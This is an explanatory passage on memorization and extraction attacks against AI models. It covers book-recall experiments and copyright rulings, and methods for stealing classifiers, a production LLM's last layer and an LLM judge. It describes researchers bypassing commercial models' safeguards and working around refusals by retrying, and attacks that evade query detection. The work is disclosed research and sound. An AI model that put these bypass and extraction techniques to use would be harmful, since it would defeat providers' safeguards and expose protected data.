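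These two studies collected whatever the models happened to output. Lawsuits by authors and publishers raised the narrower question of how much of a particular book a model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books completely, and prompting it with the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* extracted nearly the whole novel.

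People who download a model control how it generates text, while a company that sells access can add refusals and filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether long extraction also worked on four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two complied directly, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two.

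To score the output, they looked for passages that matched the book, joined passages separated by only a few differing words, and discarded any result shorter than 100 words. They then divided the number of remaining words by the number of words in the book to get near-verbatim recall. The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing the text |
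|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against using these results to rank the models. They tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4 percent figure is a poor measure of how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorized.

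The table is also unrepresentative of books in general. Most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of the book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. They recovered nothing from one novel, *The Duchess War*, with any of the four models. The procedure also failed, as expected, on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained.

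They told the companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems after the 90 days. Newer models have since replaced these four as the companies' best, and the figures may not apply to the newer models.

### When reproduction proves memorization

A model can reproduce a passage it hasn't memorized, most simply by copying it from the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked a version of the open model OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 other passages. The model succeeded equally often on both sets. Someone who had tested only the training passages could have reported this copying as a very high rate of extraction.

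Published methods can fail in the same way. One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and takes a prompt shorter than the sentence as a sign of memorization. The original demonstration used a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 13B, then got the same model to output a remark that a basketball player made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

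Their remedy is to match training text with similar text that the model can't have been trained on, and compare the two. They tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia because OLMo's training data is public.

1. Collect the passages to be tested. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends.
2. Collect controls in the same way from text outside the training data. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024.
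3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent.
4. Run the same procedure on every passage, with the same model, the same prompt length and the same way of generating text, and record the generation probability.
5. Rank the controls by this probability and set the threshold at the fifth highest. (Five is 0.1 percent of 5,001, rounded down, where 5,001 is the number of controls plus the passage being tested.)
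6. Call a passage memorized only if its probability is above the threshold.

The guarantee comes from ranking the passage together with the 5,000 controls. If the model was never trained on the passage, the passage is like another control and is equally likely to land at any of the 5,001 ranks. It beats the threshold only if it lands in the top five, and the chance of that is 5 in 5,001. Anything that makes all text easier to reproduce, such as copying from the prompt, raises the controls' scores and therefore the threshold.

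The first experiment used greedy decoding to generate only 10 tokens after each 50-token prompt. OLMo reproduced 377 of the 5,000 training passages, or 7.54 percent. The false-positive rate calculated from the 2024 controls was 1.84 percent, equivalent to 92 of 5,000 passages. About 24 percent of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54) would therefore be expected even from a model that had memorized nothing but was good at guessing how encyclopedia sentences end. We can't tell from this comparison which of the 377 were guesses.

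When OLMo had to produce 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages. The false-positive rate was 0.04 percent, which came from a single control that turned out to contain text from the training data. The longer test therefore finds fewer matches, but almost all of them are genuine.

The longer test also finds more memorization when it uses the probability of generating each ending instead of a pass-or-fail result. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, Cooper and colleagues classed 2.64 percent of the 50-token endings as memorized, compared with 1.06 percent of the 10-token endings, after subtracting the expected false positives. Many short endings are easy to guess, so a 10-token ending counted as memorized only if its probability was above 0.95. The threshold for a 50-token ending was only about 9 in a million, because ordinary text almost never reaches that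 probability.

The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the passages being tested. If Wikipedia's style had changed sharply in 2024, the newer entries would be harder to guess and the threshold would be too low. The rate also applies to each passage separately, so a test of a million passages at 0.1 percent could produce about a thousand false claims. A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorized, since a different prompt might lead the model to produce it.

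### Memorized, but too improbable to extract

Cooper and colleagues also applied the comparison to whole books. They paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training ended. They removed quotations of older works from the newer books. The *Hunger Games* prequel, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe. They set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability of any remaining 50-token passage in the newer book.

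These thresholds were very low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

It may seem odd to call a passage memorized when its probability is one in a billion billion. But text that the model was not trained on is less probable still. Recall the passage whose tokens each have a probability of 50 percent. At about 10⁻¹⁵ it is nearly a million times more probable than the highest of these thresholds, which is evidence that training on the book left a trace. It is also hopeless to wait for it to appear. If a passage has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

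1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95 percent chance of extracting the text takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand queries a second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it exceeds the threshold and can be extracted within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition, or 18.7 percent if small differences in wording are allowed.

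The 12.3 percent seems more secure than the 68.5 percent. The book comparison has only one control per book and no certified false-positive rate. Cooper and colleagues show that 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* still counts at a threshold 100,000 times higher, but over 50 tokens that means raising the average token probability only from about 38 to 48 percent. A model could conceivably gain some of that from reading thousands of reviews and plot summaries of a bestseller, without storing its sentences. Using newer books from the same series as controls, as they did for two of the pairs, reduces this problem but may not remove it, because fewer people had written about the newer books.

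### Patient notes, trade secrets and novels

People describe all of these as stolen data, but the losses are different, and so is the amount of text an attacker needs.

A few words of personal data can be enough to cause harm. The harm to Anna is complete once a stranger reads the name of her diagnosis. Short matches are weak evidence of memorization in ordinary prose, but a model that gives the right ten-digit phone number after someone's name has very likely memorized it, because there are ten billion possible numbers. Public availability only partly excuses such a leak. The contact details extracted from GPT-2 were already on the web, but the person had not put them there for a chatbot to repeat to strangers.

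A trade secret has value only while competitors don't know it, so a single disclosure to one of them can destroy that value. If an engineer's description of a manufacturing process gets into a training set, a paraphrase that gives the right temperature is as damaging as a quotation, and every test described above would miss it. Checking for a leak is also risky for the owner, because running the standard test on another company's model means sending that company the first half of the secret. None of the studies above set out to look for trade secrets, and their results on famous novels are a poor guide to what happens with a document that appeared in the data once.

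A published book is not secret. The run that recovered most of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than a new hardback, and Ahmed and colleagues quote an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." Authors usually complain that a company copied their book without paying and now sells a product containing it. Extraction matters mainly as evidence for that complaint, which is why so much of the research has ended up in court.

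### Does the model contain a copy?

Two European courts gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and simple requests, such as asking for a song's words, returned them almost unchanged. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not texts. The court largely sided with GEMA. It held that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters as probability values are still a reproduction, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model they were. It also rejected OpenAI's defence under the European exception for text and data mining. As Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains, the judges thought the exception covered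 temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. That left the claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy". According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge ruled that an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion had not.

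The rulings conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the Munich case, a model reproduced songs in response to a simple question. The London case involved a different kind of model, a different statute, and no live claim about outputs. For works that a model does reproduce, the Munich court's view of the technical question seems closer to the evidence. If a model recites a long text that was not in the prompt, the information must be stored somewhere, most obviously in its weights. This doesn't mean that a model contains a copy of everything it was trained on, and the book experiments suggest that most models contain no copy of most books.

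BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* recounts how the Munich court inferred memorization by comparing the lyrics with the chatbot's output. Unlike a matched comparison, this method has no controls. That probably made no difference in this case, because nobody disputed that the songs were in the training data and the passages were too long to match by coincidence. Controls could matter a great deal in a case about two lines of a chorus, which could match by chance.

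The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in ruling for GEMA against the music generator Suno. According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, the court held that a stored work is an unlawful copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve its entire content. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in a journalists' union newsletter, says the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which are still copies although they discard some detail. Some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* are apparently in the model but would take longer to extract than the universe will last, and a test based on retrieval would leave their status open.

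None of these rulings is final. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was appealing, and Suno has said it will too. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in 2026. Neither the OpenAI nor the Getty appeal appears to have been decided by early October 2026.

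American courts have mostly focused on training. Ahmed and colleagues note that two judgments from 2025 found that training a language model can, within limits, be fair use, which is a defence to copyright infringement. In both cases, the judges remarked that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Studies like the one on *Harry Potter* could supply such evidence in a later case.

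### Deduplication and output filters

The same news story or licence text can appear thousands of times in a collection of web pages, and this repetition makes a model much more likely to memorize it. Developers can remove the repeats before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, the collection of web text that Hayes and colleagues later used. When they trained models on deduplicated data, the models produced memorized text about ten times less often.

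Deduplication takes few resources and seems well worth doing, but it doesn't stop memorization. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted strings from GPT-2 that appeared in only one training document. Software that looks for exact repeats will also miss a chapter that reappears with different punctuation, and the text of a popular novel remains in thousands of separate quotations. Repeats like these also weaken the protection of differential privacy. A hospital that trains a model with ten passes over the same notes repeats each note ten times, however carefully it removed the duplicates.

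An output filter compares what the model is about to send with a list of protected texts and blocks anything too similar. This can work for a catalogue of novels or song lyrics, but it can't protect a phone number that nobody put on the list. A filter that requires an exact match will also let through a passage with a few words changed. Ahmed and colleagues often sent hundreds of requests to continue a book without a filter stopping them. A filter on a company's servers also doesn't check the output of a model that people can download and run themselves.

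Filters also leave the memorized text in the weights. Blocking prompts was enough to end Getty's claim about outputs, but under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that blocks every lyric could still be liable for the copy inside its model.

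## Reconstructing a classifier from its answers

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering part of its design, from its answers to queries. For example, a software firm could pay for access to the hospital's relapse model and use the answers to build a rival product. The firm could do this without learning anything about Anna or any other patient.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three standards for judging a copy. Let f be the target, f̂ the copy, and y the true label of an input x.

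- Task accuracy is the probability that f̂(x) = y on realistic inputs. The copy should be right as often as possible, even where the target is wrong.
- Fidelity is the probability that f̂(x) = f(x) on some chosen range of inputs. The copy should give the target's answers, including its errors.
- Functional equivalence means that f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input.

A copy can be as accurate as the original classifier and still often disagree with it. If two malware classifiers each label 90 percent of files correctly but make their mistakes on different files, they disagree on 20 percent of files.

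Jagielski and colleagues match these standards to attackers' motives. A thief, such as the rival antivirus vendor, needs accuracy and would rather not inherit the target's errors. An attacker preparing a later attack, such as the malware author, needs fidelity, because a copy is useless if it catches the files that the real product misses. Functional equivalence would suit either attacker but is much harder to achieve.

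### Solving for the weights

Some of the earliest work came from research on evading spam filters. In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed how to reverse-engineer a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant (the bias), and gives a positive label if the total is above zero. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how an attacker can do this using only the labels, by searching along lines between inputs with different labels for points almost exactly on the boundary, then calculating the weights from those points.

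By 2016, attackers often had much more to work with. Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise probabilities along with the labels. For logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, this reduces extraction to school algebra. The model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is the bias. Taking the log-odds undoes the curve:

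log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. Suppose the hospital's model uses only two features, the number of earlier relapses (x₁) and the time in stable housing (x₂), both scaled so that 0 is average. The attacker sends three queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
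| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0759 | −2.5 | w₂ + b = −2.5 |

The bias is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −3. The attacker now has the whole model and can work out that a patient at (1, 1) has log-odds of −0.5, or a 38 percent chance of relapse, without asking the hospital.

Copying a logistic model with d features takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average for the logistic models they tested, and the copies matched the targets on every input they tried. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of training records, so a hospital with ten million records would be no better protected than one with 10,000. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services. Copying one Amazon model, which recognised handwritten digits, took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

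Decision trees need a different method because they send each input through a series of tests to an endpoint with a fixed label and confidence value. This value is often unique to the endpoint, so it shows which one an input reached. An attacker can find the threshold at each test by changing one feature at a time and watching for the value to change. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to recover an exact copy of a BigML tree with 26 endpoints.

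### Why labels alone cost more

Suppose the hospital stops returning probabilities and says only whether relapse is more likely than not. The query at (0, 0) now shows only that the bias is positive. The attacker has to search for the points where the label flips, x₁ = −0.25 on one axis and x₂ = 0.167 on the other. Halving an interval of length 1 ten times locates each crossing to within about 0.001, so the attack takes more than 20 queries instead of three.

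The attacker also learns less from them. The crossings reveal that b, w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio 1 : 4 : −6, but not how large they are, because doubling all three would leave every label the same. The copy can therefore reproduce the hospital's labels but not its probabilities.

Tramèr and colleagues found that Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Another method needed fewer queries. It trained a rough copy, queried the target on the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain, and retrained the copy on the answers. The copy matched the target on over 99 percent of tested inputs after 827 queries on average. Even the fiftyfold increase would have been little defence, since 2,050 queries would have cost about 20 cents at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged at the time.

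### Learning from the answers

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, so the answers no longer give linear equations. Attackers usually have the target label a collection of inputs and train a new network on the answers, which is distillation without the owner's permission.

Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy an image classifier with 193 million parameters that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attackers had 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public research collection. They measured how often the right label was among a network's top five guesses. A network trained on the target's answers scored 94.3 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for one trained on ImageNet's own labels and 97.2 percent for the target. The target's answers were more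 useful for training than the public labels, but the copy gained only a small part of the advantage of the private photographs. An attacker would presumably gain more in a field without good public labels.

Attackers can also replace many of the queries with unlabeled data. In an attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 95.8 percent accuracy, the attackers had the target's training images without the labels. They built a copy with 88 percent accuracy using 250 queries, and the copy learned partly from its own guesses about those images. Without this technique, 4,000 queries produced a slightly worse copy.

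Fidelity is harder to achieve by training. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who had the target's exact training set and settings. The copies still agreed with the target on only 93.4 percent of ordinary test images and 67.1 percent of adversarial examples. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7 percent, because graphics chips also introduce small variations.

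### Finding where a network bends

For a closer match, the attacker has to recover the weights. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which outputs a neuron's weighted sum z when it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off, and these inputs are called critical points.

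In the single-neuron network f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), the sum inside the brackets is zero at the point (1, 1). An attacker who moves through this point sees the slope jump by 6 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Moving along both features equally produces a jump of 3 (6 − 3) rather than 9 (6 + 3), so the weights have opposite signs. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 : −1, and the bias must be −1 on the same scale because the sum is zero at (1, 1).

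Jagielski and colleagues extended this idea to networks with one layer of many neurons:

1. Query the target along a line through the space of inputs and find the points where the slope changes.
2. At each point, measure the jump in slope along every feature. The other neurons don't switch there, so their contributions cancel and the jump comes from one neuron.
3. Work out that neuron's weights and bias from the jumps, as in the example.
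4. Use further queries to determine on which side of the crease the neuron is active.
5. Solve for the final layer, which is now a set of linear equations.

Copying a 100,000-parameter network that recognised handwritten digits took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.98 percent of test images. The attack didn't recover the original weights exactly. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change any of the network's answers, so no number of queries can determine which version the owner has.

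*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to deeper networks by recovering the first layer, removing it and repeating the attack on the next. Deeper neurons are harder to reach because their inputs come from earlier neurons, and the attacker can't see the weights on inputs from neurons that are switched off. The usual solution, described in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), is to collect several critical points for the same neuron while different earlier neurons are active, and combine the partial results. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) applied an improved attack to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

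These results are impressive, but they rely on assumptions that favor the attacker. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and receives complete outputs computed with 64-bit arithmetic. Later researchers have tried to drop some of these assumptions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters from labels alone, within several hours on one processor core. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, question how well label-only attacks scale. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the requirement that the attacker know the architecture.

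No such attack can be efficient against every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks give a non-zero answer on only a tiny fraction of inputs, which the attacker has to find by trial and error. For one such network, with only 30 neurons in a layer and input features that can each take 256 values, the search could require about 10²⁴ queries. Nobody would build such a network for a practical purpose.

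### The last layer of a language model

These methods don't work on large language models. Such models take words as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount, and they are far larger and contain components that the attacks can't handle. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from the output end and recovers only the last layer.

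A language model first turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, its hidden state g(p). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

The hidden dimension h is much smaller than the vocabulary size l. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. This limits the outputs the model can produce. In a model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, every output is a list of five scores, but each list is a combination of the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two independent outputs, every later output is a combination of those two.

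For a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and stacks the outputs in a matrix Q. The rank of Q, which is the number of independent outputs, equals h. Rounding errors make every output look slightly independent, so the attacker calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the drop came within one or two of the true value of h, 2,048.

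The same calculation gives the last layer in the form W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker can't remove G, because a model with the layer W·G and hidden states altered to match would give identical answers.

Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five beside a fixed reference token, then subtracted the bias. By repeating this, they recovered every token's score relative to the reference. They tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

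| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggest forbidding customers from combining the bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Removing the bias would stop the attack, but some customers use it to control what a model writes. A provider can also disguise the dimension, as the researchers did when they padded GPT-2 Small so that its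 hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768.

They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) makes some progress on both layers. Many models scale their hidden states to lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere. Fitting its shape removes about half of the uncertainty in G. The paper also shows that the outputs can reveal a narrow bottleneck just before the last layer, though not the weights there.

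### Copying a model's judgment

Attackers can copy a single skill from a large model without access to its weights. One such skill is grading other models' answers, which developers often use language models to do. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) presented a method for copying this skill from text answers alone, without knowing the target's design. The targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

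A judge can score one answer, compare two, or rank several. Sun and colleagues ask the judge only for scores and derive comparisons and rankings from them. If it scores one answer 8 and another 6, they record that it prefers the first, without querying it again. Preferences derived this way matched the judge's direct comparisons about 89 percent of the time. They choose queries that are varied, that the current copy is unsure about, or that may expose a bias in the judge, and train the copy on the results.

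Across many experiments, the best copies reached 73.3 percent accuracy on scores, 87.0 percent on comparisons and 71.6 percent on rankings. A copy that gets more than one in ten comparisons wrong is far from equivalent to the original, but it could still be good enough for a company that wants a cheap judge to help train its own models.

### Defences and their weaknesses

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful. Rounding the probabilities is one of the least disruptive defences. If the hospital rounds to two decimal places, the three queries return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.08, and the attacker calculates a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −2.93, which is still a good copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their equation-solving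 attack, and that even with rounding to two places the attack still did far better than attacks using labels alone. Rounding is more effective against the search for critical points, which depends on tiny differences between answers. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that altering the probabilities breaks their version of this search. Rounding does not apply to a language model that returns only text, without probabilities.

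Rate limits help only when an attack needs more queries than an honest customer does, so no usable limit would stop an attack that needs 41 queries. For the attack on the last layer, a provider could cap the number of biased queries for each prompt at about a fifth of the hidden dimension, since each query reveals at most five scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out that a cap based on the true dimension would reveal it. The provider would also have to pool records from all its users to catch an attacker with several accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

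Query detection tries to identify customers who behave like attackers. Sun and colleagues describe PRADA, which measures how far each new query is from the customer's earlier queries with the same predicted label. For natural queries, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, which artificial queries often distort. But an attacker who submits real photographs, chosen in advance, may look like any other customer. Jagielski and colleagues note that such attacks bypass this kind of detection, and Sun and colleagues report that their own attack also withstood anomaly detection.

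A watermark is a hidden signal in the target's answers that a copy picks up during training. One system, ModelShield, instructs a language model to include certain words in its text, and the owner then checks whether a suspected copy uses them unusually often. This can help prove copying but doesn't prevent it, and the copy may not pick up the signal. Sun and colleagues describe LoRD, an extraction method that is more resistant to watermarks because it uses the target's answers as a guide instead of imitating them word for word. A watermark is also hard to hide in the answers of a judge that returns only a number.

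Fingerprinting a model does not require changing it. The owner picks unusual inputs on which the model gives distinctive answers and checks whether a suspected copy gives the same ones. The owner must be able to query the suspected copy, and further training could change its answers. The Jagielski experiments also suggest that a fingerprint made from adversarial examples will match imperfectly, because copies may agree with the target on only two-thirds of them. The owner would then need to show that independently trained models match less often.

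### What stays hidden

Extraction doesn't normally reveal the training data, because countless sets of patients could have produced a bias of 0.5 and weights of 2 and −3. One exception is kernel logistic regression, a less common method that stores some training examples inside the model. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits by extracting one of these models. An attacker can also run membership inference on a good copy, but that is a separate attack with its own errors.

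The training method is also hard to recover. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, explains that attackers can calculate some training settings by solving equations, but only if they already have the weights. Someone with only query access would have to extract the architecture and weights first. Even then, they wouldn't see the designs the developers tried and abandoned. Jagielski and colleagues note that finding a good design often costs more than the final training run.

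For a large language model, most of the weights stay hidden too. The last layer contains about 131 million of LLaMA 7B's roughly 7 billion weights, or 2 percent, and about 0.4 percent of the weights in the 65-billion-parameter version. A copy trained on a model's answers has none of the original weights. The software firm that copied the hospital's model would therefore have trouble keeping its copy up to date. If relapse patterns changed, the hospital could retrain on new records, while the firm would have to find its own patients or query the hospital's model again.

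## Copying language models at scale, and when copying is theft

A software firm that trains its own product on the answers of the hospital's relapse model uses distillation, as do most companies that build language models. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the technique to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classifier trained on a larger one's labels could do much of what the larger one did. In 2019 researchers used distillation to make DistilBERT, which was 40 percent smaller than Google's language model BERT, ran 60 percent faster and kept 97 percent of its performance. As late as October 2024, OpenAI published instructions for developers who wanted to distil its models through its own service. By 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were describing distillation by Chinese companies as an attack.

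With a language model, the developer saves the answer y to each prompt x, and the new model (the "student") trains to give those answers a high probability, by minimising

−Σ log Pr_student(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token of every saved answer. Language models do the same calculation when they train on web pages, so a company that can train a model at all can also distil one. Answers that show their working are worth more than bare results, because the student then practises each step. Providers therefore hide or summarise the working of their best models, and much of the dispute is about attempts to get at it.

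The original model (the "teacher") can also write practice tasks for a student model or grade answers against a marking scheme. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that used Claude in these ways. The student can learn from the grades by reinforcement learning, in which it produces many answers and training makes it more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

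### What people object to

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to build or improve another. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation adds that the campaign is covert and "industrial-scale", and that fraud typically makes it possible. Complaints about distillation thus tend to combine missing permission, concealment, fraud, scale and competing use. Each looks different when it is the only one that applies to the software firm.

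If the hospital gives permission, the firm can send a million queries and sell a rival product, and nobody has grounds for complaint. The hospital can therefore complain only if some permission was lacking. Lack of permission alone is weak grounds, since a student who trains a toy model on fifty answers, violating a clause she never read, also lacks permission.

Concealment matters mostly because it suggests that the firm expected a refusal. But the firm might also sign up under an employee's name to keep the hospital from guessing its plans, much as carmakers buy and dismantle competitors' cars without announcing it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and some of the people there who reach it through a disguised connection presumably want to use it, not copy it.

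Paying with a stolen credit card is the same crime whether or not the firm uses the queries to copy the model. The cardholder or the hospital loses the price of the queries, which may be far less than the model is worth.

The number of queries is a clue to copying, but a poor guide to whether the firm was entitled to send them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An honest customer may also send millions of requests, though, and copying the hospital's two-feature model took only three queries.

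The hospital fears competing use most, but this is also the hardest use to call wrong on its own, because companies learn from competitors' products all the time. The hospital has a grievance if the firm agreed not to compete this way, and major AI providers do forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

A copier who lacks permission and uses the answers to compete has broken an agreement. Fraud is wrong whatever the copier wants the answers for. Distinguishing the elements helps in assessing the accusations below, because some involve all five and others only two or three.

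### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and shared infrastructure, in some cases with supporting evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

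In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories and gave counts for five.

| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
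| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax, SenseTime | no count | |

The totals are hard to compare. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's covers two weeks and averages more than three times as many exchanges a day. Alibaba's figures for June and September cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The totals also mix different uses. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

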